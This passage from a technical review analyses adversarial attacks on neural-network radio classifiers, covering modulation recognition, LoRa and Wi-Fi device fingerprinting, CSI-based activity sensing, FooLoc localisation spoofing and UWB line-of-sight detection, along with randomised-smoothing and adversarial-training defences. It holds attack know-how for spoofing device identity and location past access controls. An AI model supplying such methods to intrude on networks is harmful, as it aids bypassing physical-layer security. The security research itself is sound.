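Inversion puts 99% of its energy into the weak sample. It does worse than even ignoring the channel when the phases happen to be right. Inversion also did poorly compared with maximum received power in the simulations, where the best attack overall was the version of maximum received power that counted any wrong label as a success. Kim and colleagues report these results as curves of accuracy against perturbation-to-noise ratio, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

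### Knowing only the statistics of the channel

An attacker can rarely measure h_a, because the receiver would not normally report it. Kim and colleagues therefore also considered an attacker who knows only the channel's distribution. This attacker simulates many possible channels, computes the best perturbation for each, and sends the first principal component of those perturbations.

An attack that used only channel statistics worked less well than one that knew the exact channel. A universal perturbation built from 40 other signals with exact knowledge of the channel even did better than one built for the exact input with only channel statistics, so knowing the channel matters more to a radio attacker than knowing the input. Their longer paper, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, adds that using a substitute network with the same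 architecture but different training data weakened the attack only slightly. When the substitute had one extra hidden layer, the attack at high power was about as weak as one that ignored the channel.

How much it helps an attacker to know the channel's statistics depends on the phases of the channel gains. If the channel rotates all samples by the same unknown angle, the principal component of the simulated perturbations recovers the right pattern but not the angle at which to send it. If each sample has its own random angle, the simulated perturbations share no pattern. If the gains have no phase, the attacker loses very little. Kim and colleagues describe the gains as complex but draw them from a Rayleigh distribution, which produces only magnitudes. They presumably added random phases, since they attribute the failure of the channel-unaware attack to phase changes, but they don't say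 how the phase varied from sample to sample.

The longer paper also covers attacks on two receivers, where a perturbation designed for the first receiver's channel had no effect on the second. To fool both with one transmission, the attacker adds the channel-corrected gradients for the two receivers and sends the combined pattern. This succeeded more often than designing two perturbations separately and mixing them. The car-key system of Kolli and colleagues has six sensors, so an attacker with one antenna would have to send a perturbation that is a compromise between six channels.

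### Sending the perturbation at the wrong phase

Suppose an attacker knows everything except one angle φ, by which the channel rotates the whole perturbation. If |h| is the strength of the channel, the first-order push becomes

|h| · ‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos φ

At 60°, half of the push remains. At 90° nothing remains, and at 180° the perturbation pushes the network towards the right answer at full strength. Over a random phase the average is

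(1/2π) ∫ cos φ dφ = 0, taken over a full circle.

The attack can still be useful when its average effect is zero, because the attacker needs only some attempts to succeed. If flipping the label takes a fraction m of the perturbation's maximum effect, the attack succeeds for a share arccos(m)/π of all phases. With twice the necessary amplitude (m = 0.5), it succeeds a third of the time, and with ten times the necessary amplitude, 47% of the time. In this linear model with two classes, the share cannot exceed a half at any power.

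Real networks can be vulnerable even to jamming signals that were not designed for perfect phase alignment. *SATversary* (2025), a study of networks that recognise satellites by their radio signals, compared jamming signals designed for random phase shifts with signals designed for perfect alignment. The signals designed for alignment did no better, and in many cases did worse, especially at high power. According to the study, they were probably overfitted, while designing for random shifts forced the other signals to generalise.

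There may also be a simpler reason. A receiver usually cannot predict the phase of an incoming signal, so a good signal classifier C should ignore a rotation of the whole input. For such a network,

C(x + e^(jφ) v) = C(e^(−jφ) x + v)

Rotating the perturbation one way has the same effect as rotating the signal the other way, and the rotated signal is another example of the same class. A universal perturbation that works on signals at every rotation therefore works whatever its own phase. Its first-order effect on the loss averages to zero over all phases, so it cannot work through that effect alone. Stronger perturbations can also act through the curvature of the loss, whose effects need not cancel.

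Many UWB networks read only the magnitudes of the taps, which gives an attacker another way to avoid the phase problem. If a tap has magnitude a and the attacker adds a much smaller amount b at angle φ relative to it, the new magnitude is about a + b cos φ. Adding a signal of magnitude 1 to a direct path of magnitude 10 can therefore give anything between 9 and 11. At an empty tap, the result is 1 whatever the phase. An attacker can therefore create peaks at empty delays without controlling the phase, but needs to control it to weaken the direct path.

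### When the channel has many echoes

The one-gain-per-sample model suits a narrow band, in which echoes merge. A UWB receiver separates them, so the perturbation arrives several times. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, use a model that allows for this. With K echoes of strength h_k, the received sample is

z_n = Σ h_k · x_(n−k) + w_n, for k from 0 to K − 1

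where x is now the attacker's signal and w is noise. Each received sample mixes K transmitted ones, which is a convolution.

In the eight-tap example, where the score is the first tap minus the rest, the FGSM pattern of −0.2 followed by seven values of +0.2 lowers it from +1 to −0.6. Suppose the attacker produces this pattern with copies of the known ranging sequence, and the path to the receiver has one echo, one tap later, with 0.8 times the strength of the direct arrival and the opposite sign. The receiver then adds the pattern

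(−0.2, 0.36, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04)

The echo nearly cancels the tail, so the score falls by only 0.8, to +0.2, and the link still counts as clear. With an echo of the same sign, the score would have fallen by 2.4. The largest change has also grown from 0.2 to 0.36, so a perturbation can be within a max-norm budget at the transmitter and exceed it at the receiver.

A channel-aware attacker runs the gradient backwards through the echo. The best pattern with the same transmitted energy is roughly

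(−0.48, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.27)

The perturbation lowers the score by 1.2, enough to change the label to NLOS. Most of its energy now goes into the first tap, whose echo lands on the second tap with the sign that lowers the score, and into the last tap, whose echo falls outside the window. Restuccia and colleagues use the same chain-rule calculation for their white-box attacks.

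They also found in simulation that fading weakened a jamming attack but did not stop it. Their attacker continuously repeats one jamming signal, designed using many recorded signals and without assuming synchronisation. The target network distinguishes 24 modulation types with 60% accuracy. The jamming cut that accuracy to a third of its original value without fading, and to half with fading and a strong attacker signal.

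In UWB ranging, the attacker may be able to measure some of the channel information these designs require. Both devices transmit, and a radio channel is nearly the same in both directions, so the attacker can listen to the receiver's messages and estimate the channel between the receiver and their own antenna. To know the phase of the taps to be weakened, the attacker also needs the response between the two legitimate devices, which this method does not reveal.

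### Randomised smoothing

All these attacks depend on details that a defender cannot know, such as the attacker's location. Kim and colleagues chose randomised smoothing, a defence that doesn't depend on those details. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label.

Suppose the most common label has a probability of at least p_A under this noise, and the runner-up a probability of at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote stays the same under any perturbation whose Euclidean norm is below the certified radius

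R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A perturbation moves the centre of the noise cloud, and the probabilities change most quickly if the boundary between the labels is flat and lies straight ahead. A flat boundary at distance d leaves a share Φ(d/σ) of the cloud on the right side, so the share reveals the distance. Any other shape of boundary with the same shares is at least as safe.

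The eight-tap classifier has a flat decision boundary, so the formula should return the exact distance to it. With σ = 0.2, the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 0.57. The score of +1 stays positive in 96% of the noisy copies, and the formula gives R = 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.354. The shortest perturbation that flips the label changes every tap by 0.125, and its norm is also 0.354. The FGSM pattern has a norm of 0.566, so it lies outside the radius.

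### What the modulation study certified

Kim and colleagues first used the noise only in training. Adding ten noisy copies of each training signal, with σ = 0.001 or 0.005, raised accuracy at every strength of attack they tested. More noise made the network better against strong perturbations but worse against weak ones. Training with noise alone gives no certificate, because the proof applies to the vote.

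For the vote, they used 20 noisy copies of each signal with σ = 0.001 and a statistical test at 95% confidence. If the winning label's lead could easily be due to chance, the system declines to answer. They describe two attacked QAM64 signals. For one, the vote was 14 to 6 in favour of the correct label. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, so the system declined. For the other, all 20 copies received the correct label.

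This test shows that the vote would probably come out the same way if the system repeated it with fresh noise. It does not show how large a perturbation the vote can withstand, and Kim and colleagues don't report a radius. If all 20 copies agree, p_A is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, and the formula gives an R of about 1.08σ, or 0.0011. Because a signal has 256 values, the noise that the defender adds has a typical norm of 16σ. The certified perturbation is therefore about 23 dB weaker than that noise.

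The defender's noise raises the receiver's noise only slightly, according to Kim and colleagues. So the vote would protect against perturbations at least 23 dB below the receiver's noise, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box attack caused errors on every signal with a perturbation at about the noise level. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the radius would increase to 4σ, still 12 dB below the added noise, and each decision would take 100,000 runs of the network.

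Newer defences for modulation classifiers often try to remove the perturbation. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) tests a denoiser on signals of 24 modulation types at 10 dB, against attacks that include AutoAttack with 10 iterations. Such tests measure resistance to particular attacks on the input array, but they don't guarantee robustness. A test with more iterations would be needed to show that 10 were enough.

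### From the input array back to the antenna

The certificate concerns the input array, but it also covers radio attacks because its proof makes no assumption about where the perturbation came from. If δ passes through a channel g, arrives late, or has the wrong phase, the network still receives some array x + r, and the vote does not change whenever ‖r‖ is below R. The defender does not need to model the channel or list possible attacks.

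To turn this into a limit on transmitted energy, the defender needs an upper bound on the channel's gain. For a fixed channel,

‖g ∗ δ‖ ≤ G_max · ‖δ‖

where G_max is the largest gain at any frequency. The channel with one inverted echo has G_max = 1.8, so the eight-tap classifier is safe from any transmission with a norm below 0.354 / 1.8 = 0.197. A defender cannot stop the attacker from coming closer or using a stronger amplifier, so the guarantee never rules out a radio attack altogether. It only sets the power that a successful attack must exceed.

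For UWB, the defender has to measure the perturbation after the software has cut out its window. The false first path described earlier had a norm of only 1, but it moved the start of the window and so changed the network's input by a norm of 13.4, about 38 times the certified radius. Smoothing the network's input therefore gives no useful protection against an attack that makes the chip choose the wrong first path. A receiver with a proven limit on false first paths, such as the one Luo and colleagues describe, would be a better defence.

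### Replayed signals on a radio testbed

Restuccia and colleagues also ran a test with real radios in an office of about 208 m². They trained a network to recognise five software-controlled radios of the same model by their hardware imperfections. All five sent the same Wi-Fi signal. The researchers then used five more radios to try to imitate the first five. The table gives the share of signals that the network assigned to the intended device.

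| Signal | Assigned to the intended device |
|---|---|
| Genuine device | 59% |
| Attacker's own signal | 20% |
| Recording of the genuine device, replayed | 30% |
| Attacker's signal through a trained filter, moderate limit | 79% |
| Attacker's signal through a trained filter, loose limit | 97% |

Guessing among five devices gives 20%, so the attackers' own signals did no better than chance. A perfect copy would presumably score 59%, like the genuine device, so replay closed about a quarter of the gap between chance and that score.

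Restuccia and colleagues attribute this failure to the channel, but their test cannot separate the channel's effect from the hardware's. A replayed signal passes through the eavesdropper's receiver and the attacker's transmitter, and both add imperfections of the kind the network had learned to detect. The legitimate receiver also corrected for much of the channel before classification. The 30% is good evidence that simple replay works poorly against this network, but weaker evidence about the effect of the channel alone.

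The trained filter changes each sample of the attacker's signal by mixing in earlier ones. A limit ε restricts the filter's weights. With ε = 0.1, the network assigned every filtered signal to the same device. The share rose to 79% at ε = 1, and to 97% with 20 weights and ε = 10. That is far above the 59% for genuine devices, so the filter probably exaggerates the features the network relies on.

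To train the filter, the attacker sends signals over the air and reads the network's output probabilities after each batch. The attacker doesn't need to measure the channel, because the output already includes its effects. Few real systems would reveal these probabilities. Restuccia and colleagues suggest using acknowledgements from the receiver as yes-or-no feedback, and a car door unlocking would give the same kind of feedback. They don't report what happens if somebody moves a radio after training.

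These signals also differ from the perturbations in the rest of the literature because the attacker sends the whole signal when nobody else is transmitting, so there is no legitimate signal to align with in time or phase. An attacker who wants to change a UWB channel impulse response during a ranging exchange has to align its signal with the legitimate one.

### Recognising LoRa devices

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, the December 2025 study by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, used real recordings but did not transmit the perturbations. For training, they recorded 36,000 packets from each of ten LoRa transmitters, with the receiver two metres away and in line of sight. A convolutional network and two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU) each identified the devices with more than 92% accuracy on every test day.

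The next table gives some of the results. An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds when it gives the label of a chosen device. The targeted success rate would be about 10% even without an attack, because the chosen device's own packets count as successes.

| Attack | Network | PSR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | convolutional | −54 dB | 87.2% |
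| PGD | convolutional | −54 dB | 96.2% |
| PGD, targeted | convolutional | −30 dB | 21.3% |
| PGD, targeted | convolutional | −25 dB | 71.6% |
| PGD, targeted | convolutional | −5 dB | 98.9% |
| Universal, separate data and a smaller network | LSTM | −30 dB | 88.2% |
| Universal, other devices, other network, delayed start | convolutional | −18 dB | 81.7% |

At −54 dB, the perturbation has about 1/500 of the signal's amplitude, and Gaussian noise of that strength had hardly any effect. PGD was more effective than FGSM here, as expected. Imitating a particular device took far more power than causing just any error.

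The last row is the closest to a real attack. Ma and colleagues designed the noise on one group of ten devices, tested it on another group with a different type of network, and started the noise only after the first part of each packet. (Their conclusion gives 80.5% for this setting instead of 81.7%.) Universal noise also kept working over time. Noise that fooled the convolutional network 83.8% of the time on data from August 2022 did about as well on packets recorded up to January 2023.

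Noise transferred less evenly between networks. Noise designed on one recurrent network fooled the others 87% to 90% of the time, but it fooled a convolutional network as little as 49% of the time. An attacker targeting a UWB classifier would therefore benefit from knowing at least its network type.

Ma and colleagues added the perturbation to the network's input, a processed spectrogram that shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. The PSR therefore refers to the spectrogram and not to radio power. The difference can be large. In a plain spectrogram, a signal X and an added signal V at relative phase φ give

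|X + V|² = |X|² + |V|² + 2|X||V| cos φ

An attacker with the right phase needs only 0.1% of the signal's amplitude to raise one spectrogram value by 0.2%. At a phase difference of 90°, the phase-dependent term vanishes and the attacker needs 4.5% of the amplitude, which takes 33 dB more power. A perturbation that looks negligible in the spectrogram may therefore require a much stronger transmission if the attacker cannot control the phase.

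## Wi-Fi sensing and localisation with physically limited perturbations

Wi-Fi researchers have tried two ways of keeping perturbations physically consistent with the radio channel. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, smoothed their perturbations to resemble changes in a real channel, then added them to stored channel state information (CSI). Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, altered a Wi-Fi device's signal before transmitting it over the air.

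Smoothing cut the average success rate of white-box attacks on networks that recognise human activities from 53.5% to 27.1% on one data set and from 75.4% to 19.3% on another. The transmitted attack targeted localisation, and moved the attacker's estimated position to within 30 cm of a chosen false position 65.7% of the time against one network and 77.5% against another.

### Two tasks and five networks

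A person moving between two Wi-Fi devices changes the CSI from packet to packet. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested networks that use these changes either to recognise activities, such as walking or falling, or to identify people by their gait. They used four data sets, one for each task from each of two public collections, NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) recorded the NTU-Fi dataset for *SenseFi*. It covers six activities and the gaits of 14 people. Each sample contains 171,000 values, from 3 antennas, 114 subcarriers (narrow frequency channels) and 500 packets. The band is 40 MHz wide, so it can separate paths only if their lengths differ by at least about 7.5 m, far more than UWB needs. The values are amplitudes only, because the raw phase at a single antenna contains random offsets.

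The five networks were:

- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer;
- LeNet, a small convolutional network;
- BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sequence in both directions;
- ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network;
- TimeSformer, a transformer originally designed for video.

The attacker can change the CSI after the software has extracted and processed it, just before classification. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes chose this position to find the most damage an attacker could do. They used six networks and three data sets in the version they published in November 2025. The success rates below come from a 2026 revision, in which they kept three of those networks and both NTU-Fi data sets and added the MLP and TimeSformer networks and the CSI-Bench data set.

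### What 20 dB allows

The budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm relative to the norm of the sample:

‖δ‖ = 10^(−S/20) · ‖x‖

where S is the signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels. A budget of 20 dB is therefore a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −20 dB, and the perturbation has 10% of the signal's norm. The share is 1% at 40 dB, 32% at 10 dB and 56% at 5 dB.

These percentages may not measure radio energy, because in the November version Gopalakrishnan and Hailes standardised each subcarrier before the attack, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A 20 dB perturbation then changes a typical value by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a subcarrier with a mean amplitude of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the change is 0.1, or 1% of the amplitude, which is a PSR of −40 dB on the original signal. A transmitter could therefore need much less relative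 power than the stated budget suggests, at least if it could control everything else.

### Making the perturbation smooth

The November version describes a procedure that modifies the perturbation after every step of the attack:

1. Mix each subcarrier's perturbation with those of its neighbours.
2. Smooth the perturbation over time with a Gaussian filter, because people and objects change a channel gradually.
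3. Mix the perturbations at different antennas according to the correlations between those antennas in clean CSI.
4. Penalise the attack if a batch of perturbed samples looks statistically different from clean ones.
5. Rescale the result to the full budget.

For the first step, the weight between subcarriers i and j is

C_ij = exp( −(2πτ · |f_i − f_j|)² )

where τ is the channel's delay spread. (An alternative formula has a slower decay.) With a delay spread of 50 ns and subcarriers 0.3125 MHz apart, the weight is 0.79 for a subcarrier five places away, 0.38 at ten places and 0.02 at twenty. A perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 would almost vanish, while one that changes slowly across the band would survive.

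The procedure smooths the perturbation again at every step, even if it already satisfies the limits, so only the smoothest patterns remain after many steps. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call this a projection, but a true projection would leave such a perturbation unchanged. The repeated smoothing makes the limits stricter than the formulas alone would make them, and some of the fall in attack success may come from a hampered search. An attack that searched directly among perturbations of a fixed smoothness would separate the effect of the limits from that of the hampered search.

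### White-box, transfer and universal attacks

The white-box attack was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also tested universal perturbations and transfer between networks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate in per cent.

| Attack | Limits | NTU-Fi activity | NTU-Fi identity | CSI-Bench activity | CSI-Bench identity |
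|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | no | 53.5 ± 44.6 | 8.2 ± 20.7 | 75.4 ± 35.3 | 2.2 ± 6.6 |
| White-box | yes | 27.1 ± 28.3 | 7.0 ± 19.6 | 19.3 ± 22.8 | 5.4 ± 11.7 |
| Transfer | no | 8.8 ± 10.3 | 0.8 ± 2.4 | 14.4 ± 16.9 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Transfer | yes | 3.5 ± 5.2 | 0.8 ± 2.3 | 5.0 ± 8.0 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
| Universal, 10 dB | no | 59.1 ± 26.9 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 72.3 ± 23.8 | 10.9 ± 10.8 |
| Universal, 10 dB | yes | 30.3 ± 11.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 20.5 ± 15.8 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

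The standard deviations describe differences between networks and budgets, not measurement error. Success rates lie between 0% and 100%, so with a mean of 53.5% the standard deviation can be at most about 50 points. The reported 44.6 is close to this maximum, so most combinations of network and budget gave success rates near 0% or 100%. The mean therefore depends heavily on which budgets Gopalakrishnan and Hailes chose, and more tests at 40 dB would have lowered it.

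The same networks faced both kinds of attack, so the wide spreads do not make the effect of smoothing uncertain. The size of the effect varied, however. For example, smoothing cut the attack success rate from 98.4% to 30.3% for BiLSTM on CSI-Bench activities, but only from 96.9% to 51.2% for LeNet on NTU-Fi activities.

Attacks transferred poorly between architectures. On activity recognition, transferred attacks had an average success rate of 2.1% on NTU-Fi and 3.6% on CSI-Bench at 20 dB, 7.7% and 13.0% at 10 dB, and 14.5% and 22.1% at 5 dB, where the perturbation's norm is more than half the signal's.

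Other Wi-Fi researchers had more success without access to the target network. In *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who overhears the sensing signals but doesn't know what they mean. The attacker clusters the signals, trains a substitute network to predict the cluster, and uses that network to compute perturbations. The average success rate was 80%. It is hard to say why transfer worked so much better for gestures, because the two studies used different tasks, data and networks, but a defender should not rely on the low figures from a single benchmark.

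At 10 dB and without limits, the universal attack succeeded on most activity samples. Its success rates are not directly comparable with the white-box averages because those include results at weaker budgets.

### The network that looked most robust

The revision concludes that simple architectures are more resilient than complex ones. The main evidence is that white-box attacks succeeded less often against the MLP than against the other four networks. Average success rates were 4.2% for the MLP and 33.3% to 60.6% for the others on NTU-Fi activities, and 29.0% and 45.2% to 63.0% respectively on CSI-Bench activities.

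The MLP is simple but large. For NTU-Fi activities it takes 42.76 MiB, or 11.2 million parameters at four bytes each. That is about as many as ResNet18 had in the November version and more than three times as many as LeNet.

The abstract of the November version called smaller models less robust. This seemingly opposite conclusion was about different networks, with only 29,000 to 82,000 parameters, which the revision no longer includes. Neither version varied a network's size while keeping its design fixed, so neither shows how size alone affects robustness.

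The MLP's low white-box figure is also suspicious. On NTU-Fi activities, perturbations transferred from other networks fooled it 7.5% of the time on average, more often than perturbations computed on the MLP itself. Universal perturbations at 10 dB fooled it 34.3% of the time. An attacker who knows the network and tailors a perturbation to each input should do at least as well with the same budget. Yet the white-box rate had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points, so if 10 dB was one of three or four equally represented budgets, white-box attacks at 10 dB fooled the MLP at most about 9% of the time on average.

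Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a warning sign of gradient masking. The white-box search may have failed on the MLP because the MLP's gradients were uninformative or the attack's settings were poor. Random restarts and a gradient-free attack would help show whether the MLP is robust or whether adversarial examples exist but are hard to find.

The universal results contain a second sign that the search was poor. The mean and standard deviation printed for each network summarise just two success rates, one with the limits and one without, so both can be recovered. For the MLP on NTU-Fi activities, they are 43% with the limits and 25% without; the opposite assignment doesn't fit the averages over all five networks. Every smoothed perturbation within the budget is also available to the attacker without limits, so the unlimited search failed to find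 at least one much better perturbation. The white-box attack on CSI-Bench identities also succeeds more often with the limits (5.4%) than without them (2.2%).

### Activities and identities faced different attacks

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that person identification is inherently much more resistant to attack than activity recognition, but they used targeted attacks on person identification and untargeted attacks on activity recognition. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong label counts as a success. In a gesture study, Yin and colleagues reached up to 97% success with untargeted attacks and up to 82% with targeted ones.

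The difference can be much larger when there are many classes. If an attack made the network misidentify all 14 people in NTU-Fi, with the wrong names spread evenly over the other 13, the targeted success rate would be 1/13, or 7.7%. The reported rates of 8.2% and 7.0% could therefore come from a network that still identifies most people correctly or from one that identifies nobody correctly.

The November version used both kinds of attack on activities and identities. Success rates were broadly comparable across its three data sets, including the NTU-Fi identity set, which looks so resistant in the revision. This suggests that the change in attack explains at least part of the gap.

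The universal attacks could provide a fairer comparison. The November version describes them as inherently untargeted. If the revision used them that way for both tasks, the NTU-Fi results of 59.1% for activities and 0.6% for identities would be good evidence of a real difference between the tasks. However, the revision refers specifically to "untargeted" activity performance for these attacks, which leaves some doubt about whether the identity attacks were also untargeted.

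LeNet is an exception to the pattern. White-box attacks on NTU-Fi identities succeeded 33.2% of the time against LeNet and at most 2.6% of the time against the other four networks, so LeNet accounts for most of the average success rate.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and chooses the most common label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

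| Defence | Measure | NTU-Fi activity | NTU-Fi identity | CSI-Bench activity | CSI-Bench identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | clean | 95.2 ± 4.8 | 95.8 ± 3.6 | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 97.6 ± 5.0 |
| Adversarial training | attacked | 36.3 ± 41.0 | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 9.0 ± 12.6 | 98.5 ± 3.3 |
| Randomised smoothing | clean | 93.7 ± 4.4 | 96.5 ± 1.5 | 77.8 ± 15.3 | 99.6 ± 0.7 |
| Randomised smoothing | attacked | 28.6 ± 40.5 | 97.8 ± 4.0 | 22.5 ± 30.6 | 99.8 ± 0.5 |
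| Randomised smoothing | certified | 82.1 ± 14.8 | 82.5 ± 19.9 | 39.1 ± 16.3 | 86.1 ± 30.9 |

Both defences kept clean accuracy high, except on CSI-Bench activities, but neither reliably protected activity recognition. The defended networks were trained at 20 dB and tested at 10 dB, so the test perturbations had about three times the norm of those in training. This difference partly explains the weak results.

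For identities, accuracy is higher under attack than on clean data, so the two rows cannot measure the same thing. The figure under attack is probably 100% minus the targeted success rate. By that measure, the network would score 100% even if the attack made it misidentify every person, as long as it never output the identity the attacker chose.

They prefer randomised smoothing overall, largely because it comes with a certificate. Certified accuracy should be a lower limit on accuracy under attack, yet on NTU-Fi activities it is 82.1% and the attacked accuracy is 28.6%. The certificate must therefore cover much smaller perturbations than the attack uses. The mean certified radius was 0.59. If the inputs were standardised as in the November version, a sample of 171,000 values has a norm of about 414, and an attack at 10 dB has a norm of about 131, over 200 times the radius. The certificate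 then corresponds to a PSR of about −57 dB and gives no guarantee against the attacks in the table.

Yin and colleagues certified 70.1% of gesture samples at a PSR of −43 dB, a level far weaker than that of the perturbations here. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of FGSM to as little as 6% and that of PGD to 15.9%, compared with 7% and 29.1% for randomised smoothing. Smoothing kept the success rate of universal perturbations below 2%.

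Adversarial training adds computation only during training. In the November version, each batch needed 20 attack steps from each of five starting points, or about 100 additional gradient computations. Randomised smoothing multiplies the computation for every decision by the number of noisy copies. On a small device, the MLP takes an estimated 1.12 ms per NTU-Fi sample and LeNet takes an estimated 446.31 ms. A vote over 100 copies would therefore take 0.11 seconds with the MLP but 45 seconds with LeNet, which is too long to be useful for detecting a fall.

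The smoothness limits also increased the time needed to compute a perturbation, from 11.5 to 47.3 ms for BiLSTM on CSI-Bench and from 103.9 to 279.3 ms for LeNet on NTU-Fi. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes see this slowdown as a form of protection, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who computes a universal perturbation in advance and reuses it.

They state that they perturbed processed CSI without transmitting anything, and that the next step is to compare their smoothed perturbations with data from real wireless attacks. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that unconstrained attacks substantially overestimate the danger over the air. The experiments show that smoothed perturbations did less damage than unsmoothed ones, but not that a radio attacker has to produce smoothed ones.

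### Changing the transmitted signal

In FooLoc, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker is the device that the system is meant to locate. An access point estimates the channel to a phone or robot vacuum cleaner and feeds the channel amplitudes to a neural network, which returns a position. A device outside a permitted area could use the attack to appear inside it and gain access to the network.

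Wi-Fi devices begin each packet with a known training signal. If s_k is its value on subcarrier k and y_k is what arrives, the access point estimates the channel as h_k = y_k / s_k. The attacker multiplies each training value by a weight γ_k before sending it, and the estimate becomes

ĥ_k = γ_k · h_k · s_k / s_k = γ_k · h_k

The perturbation therefore multiplies each subcarrier by a weight. It can scale a strong subcarrier by 10%, for example, but can't add a fixed amount to it regardless of the channel. If the access point has several antennas, the same weights apply to all of them, so with two antennas and 56 subcarriers the attacker controls 56 values instead of 112.

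As in the radio tests of Restuccia and colleagues, the attacker sends the whole packet, so it does not have to align its perturbation with a legitimate signal. The attacker also multiplies the message by the same weights. These cancel when the access point corrects for the channel, so the message arrives intact and only the estimated position is wrong.

The attacker cannot read the access point's channel estimate, but can make a similar one from the packets that the access point sends out, since radio waves follow much the same paths in both directions. The attacker collects many such estimates at one place and looks for weights that minimise

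average of max(0, distance to the false position − d) + β · ‖Δγ‖

where d is the permitted miss, and Δγ contains the differences between neighbouring weights. For an untargeted attack, the first term instead pushes the estimate away from the true position. Each weight stays within 15% of 1, which also keeps the PSR below −16.5 dB.

Xiao and colleagues smooth the weights to make them harder to notice. Physics doesn't require this, since a transmitter can give neighbouring subcarriers quite different weights, and their targeted attacks did produce more abrupt changes than their untargeted ones. The smoothing used by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes would rule out some perturbations that this attacker can send. It would also allow some that this attacker can't send, because it mixes perturbations between antennas and doesn't force all antennas to share the same weights.

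### Position errors

Xiao and colleagues first tested the attack on recordings from a 12 × 18 m meeting room. They used two ordinary Wi-Fi routers, one as the access point and the other as the device. They trained the networks on 10,000 samples from 40 positions and attacked them at 40 other positions nearby. The table gives distances in metres before and after the attack, for a fully connected and a convolutional network.

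| Attack and measure | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: median distance from true position | 0.60 → 1.48 | 0.54 → 1.28 |
| Targeted: median distance from false position | 1.59 → 0.53 | 1.56 → 0.55 |
| Targeted: 90th percentile, from false position | 3.08 → 1.42 | 2.93 → 1.38 |
| Untargeted: median distance from true position | 0.60 → 3.30 | 0.54 → 3.45 |
| Untargeted: 90th percentile, from true position | 1.85 → 5.55 | 1.93 → 5.41 |

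Targeted attacks succeeded 74.1% and 71.8% of the time, where success meant an estimate within 0.75 m of the false position. Untargeted attacks succeeded 94.4% and 92.4% of the time. The PSR was about −19 dB throughout.

Xiao and colleagues chose false positions close to the true ones, taking the nearest points outside the network's usual error range. Before the attack, the network's estimates were typically only 1.6 m from these false positions. The results don't show that an attacker at one end of the room could appear to be at the other.

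They also tested a black-box attacker, who computes the weights on one network and uses them against the other. The attack was less effective this way, but it still did better than random weights that varied by up to 45% against the fully connected network, and about as well as them against the convolutional network. In both cases its perturbation was much smaller than that of the random weights, which have a PSR of about −12 dB.

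They then transmitted the altered signals between two programmable radios in a corridor, while people used the stairs at one end. They trained the networks at ten positions 60 cm apart and attacked them at ten others. A targeted attack succeeded if the network's estimate fell within 30 cm of a false position 1.8 m from the true one. Targeted attacks succeeded 65.7% of the time against the fully connected network and 77.5% against the convolutional one, while untargeted attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. They don't report the position errors for this test.

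This is much stronger evidence that a radio attack works than success on stored data. But the attacker had the advantage of knowing its own position and the network's parameters, and it could prepare the weights at the exact place from which it later transmitted. The network was also trained on only ten positions in one corridor, which may have made it easier to fool than one trained on a whole building.

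### A defence that cancels the weights

Xiao and colleagues tested no defence. Their own formula suggests one, because every antenna receives the same weight on a given subcarrier. If the network used the ratio between two antennas as its input, the weights would cancel:

γ_k · h_1k / (γ_k · h_2k) = h_1k / h_2k

According to Yang and colleagues, Wi-Fi researchers already use such ratios to reduce noise, mostly in systems based on physical models instead of neural networks. The ratio discards some information, so its effect on localisation accuracy would have to be measured. An attacker with two transmitting antennas could also defeat it, because the two signals combine differently at each receiving antenna.

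Comparing the channel in both directions, as Gou and colleagues do to protect UWB ranging, would not work here. Their check assumes that both devices are honest and the attacker is an outsider, but here the attacker is one of the two devices and could report a false measurement.

### From subcarriers to taps

A multiplication in frequency becomes a convolution in delay. If a dishonest UWB tag filters its pulses with a response g(t), the receiver estimates

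ĥ(t) = g(t) ∗ h(t)

so every path in the channel carries the same extra copies of the pulse. Take the eight-tap response (10, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), whose score of +1 means a clear link, and assume that all taps have the same phase. If the tag adds one copy a tap later at 6% of the original strength, the response becomes (10, 3.6, 2.18, 1.12, 1.06, 1.06, 0.56, 0.53). The score falls to −0.11, and the classifier labels the link blocked.

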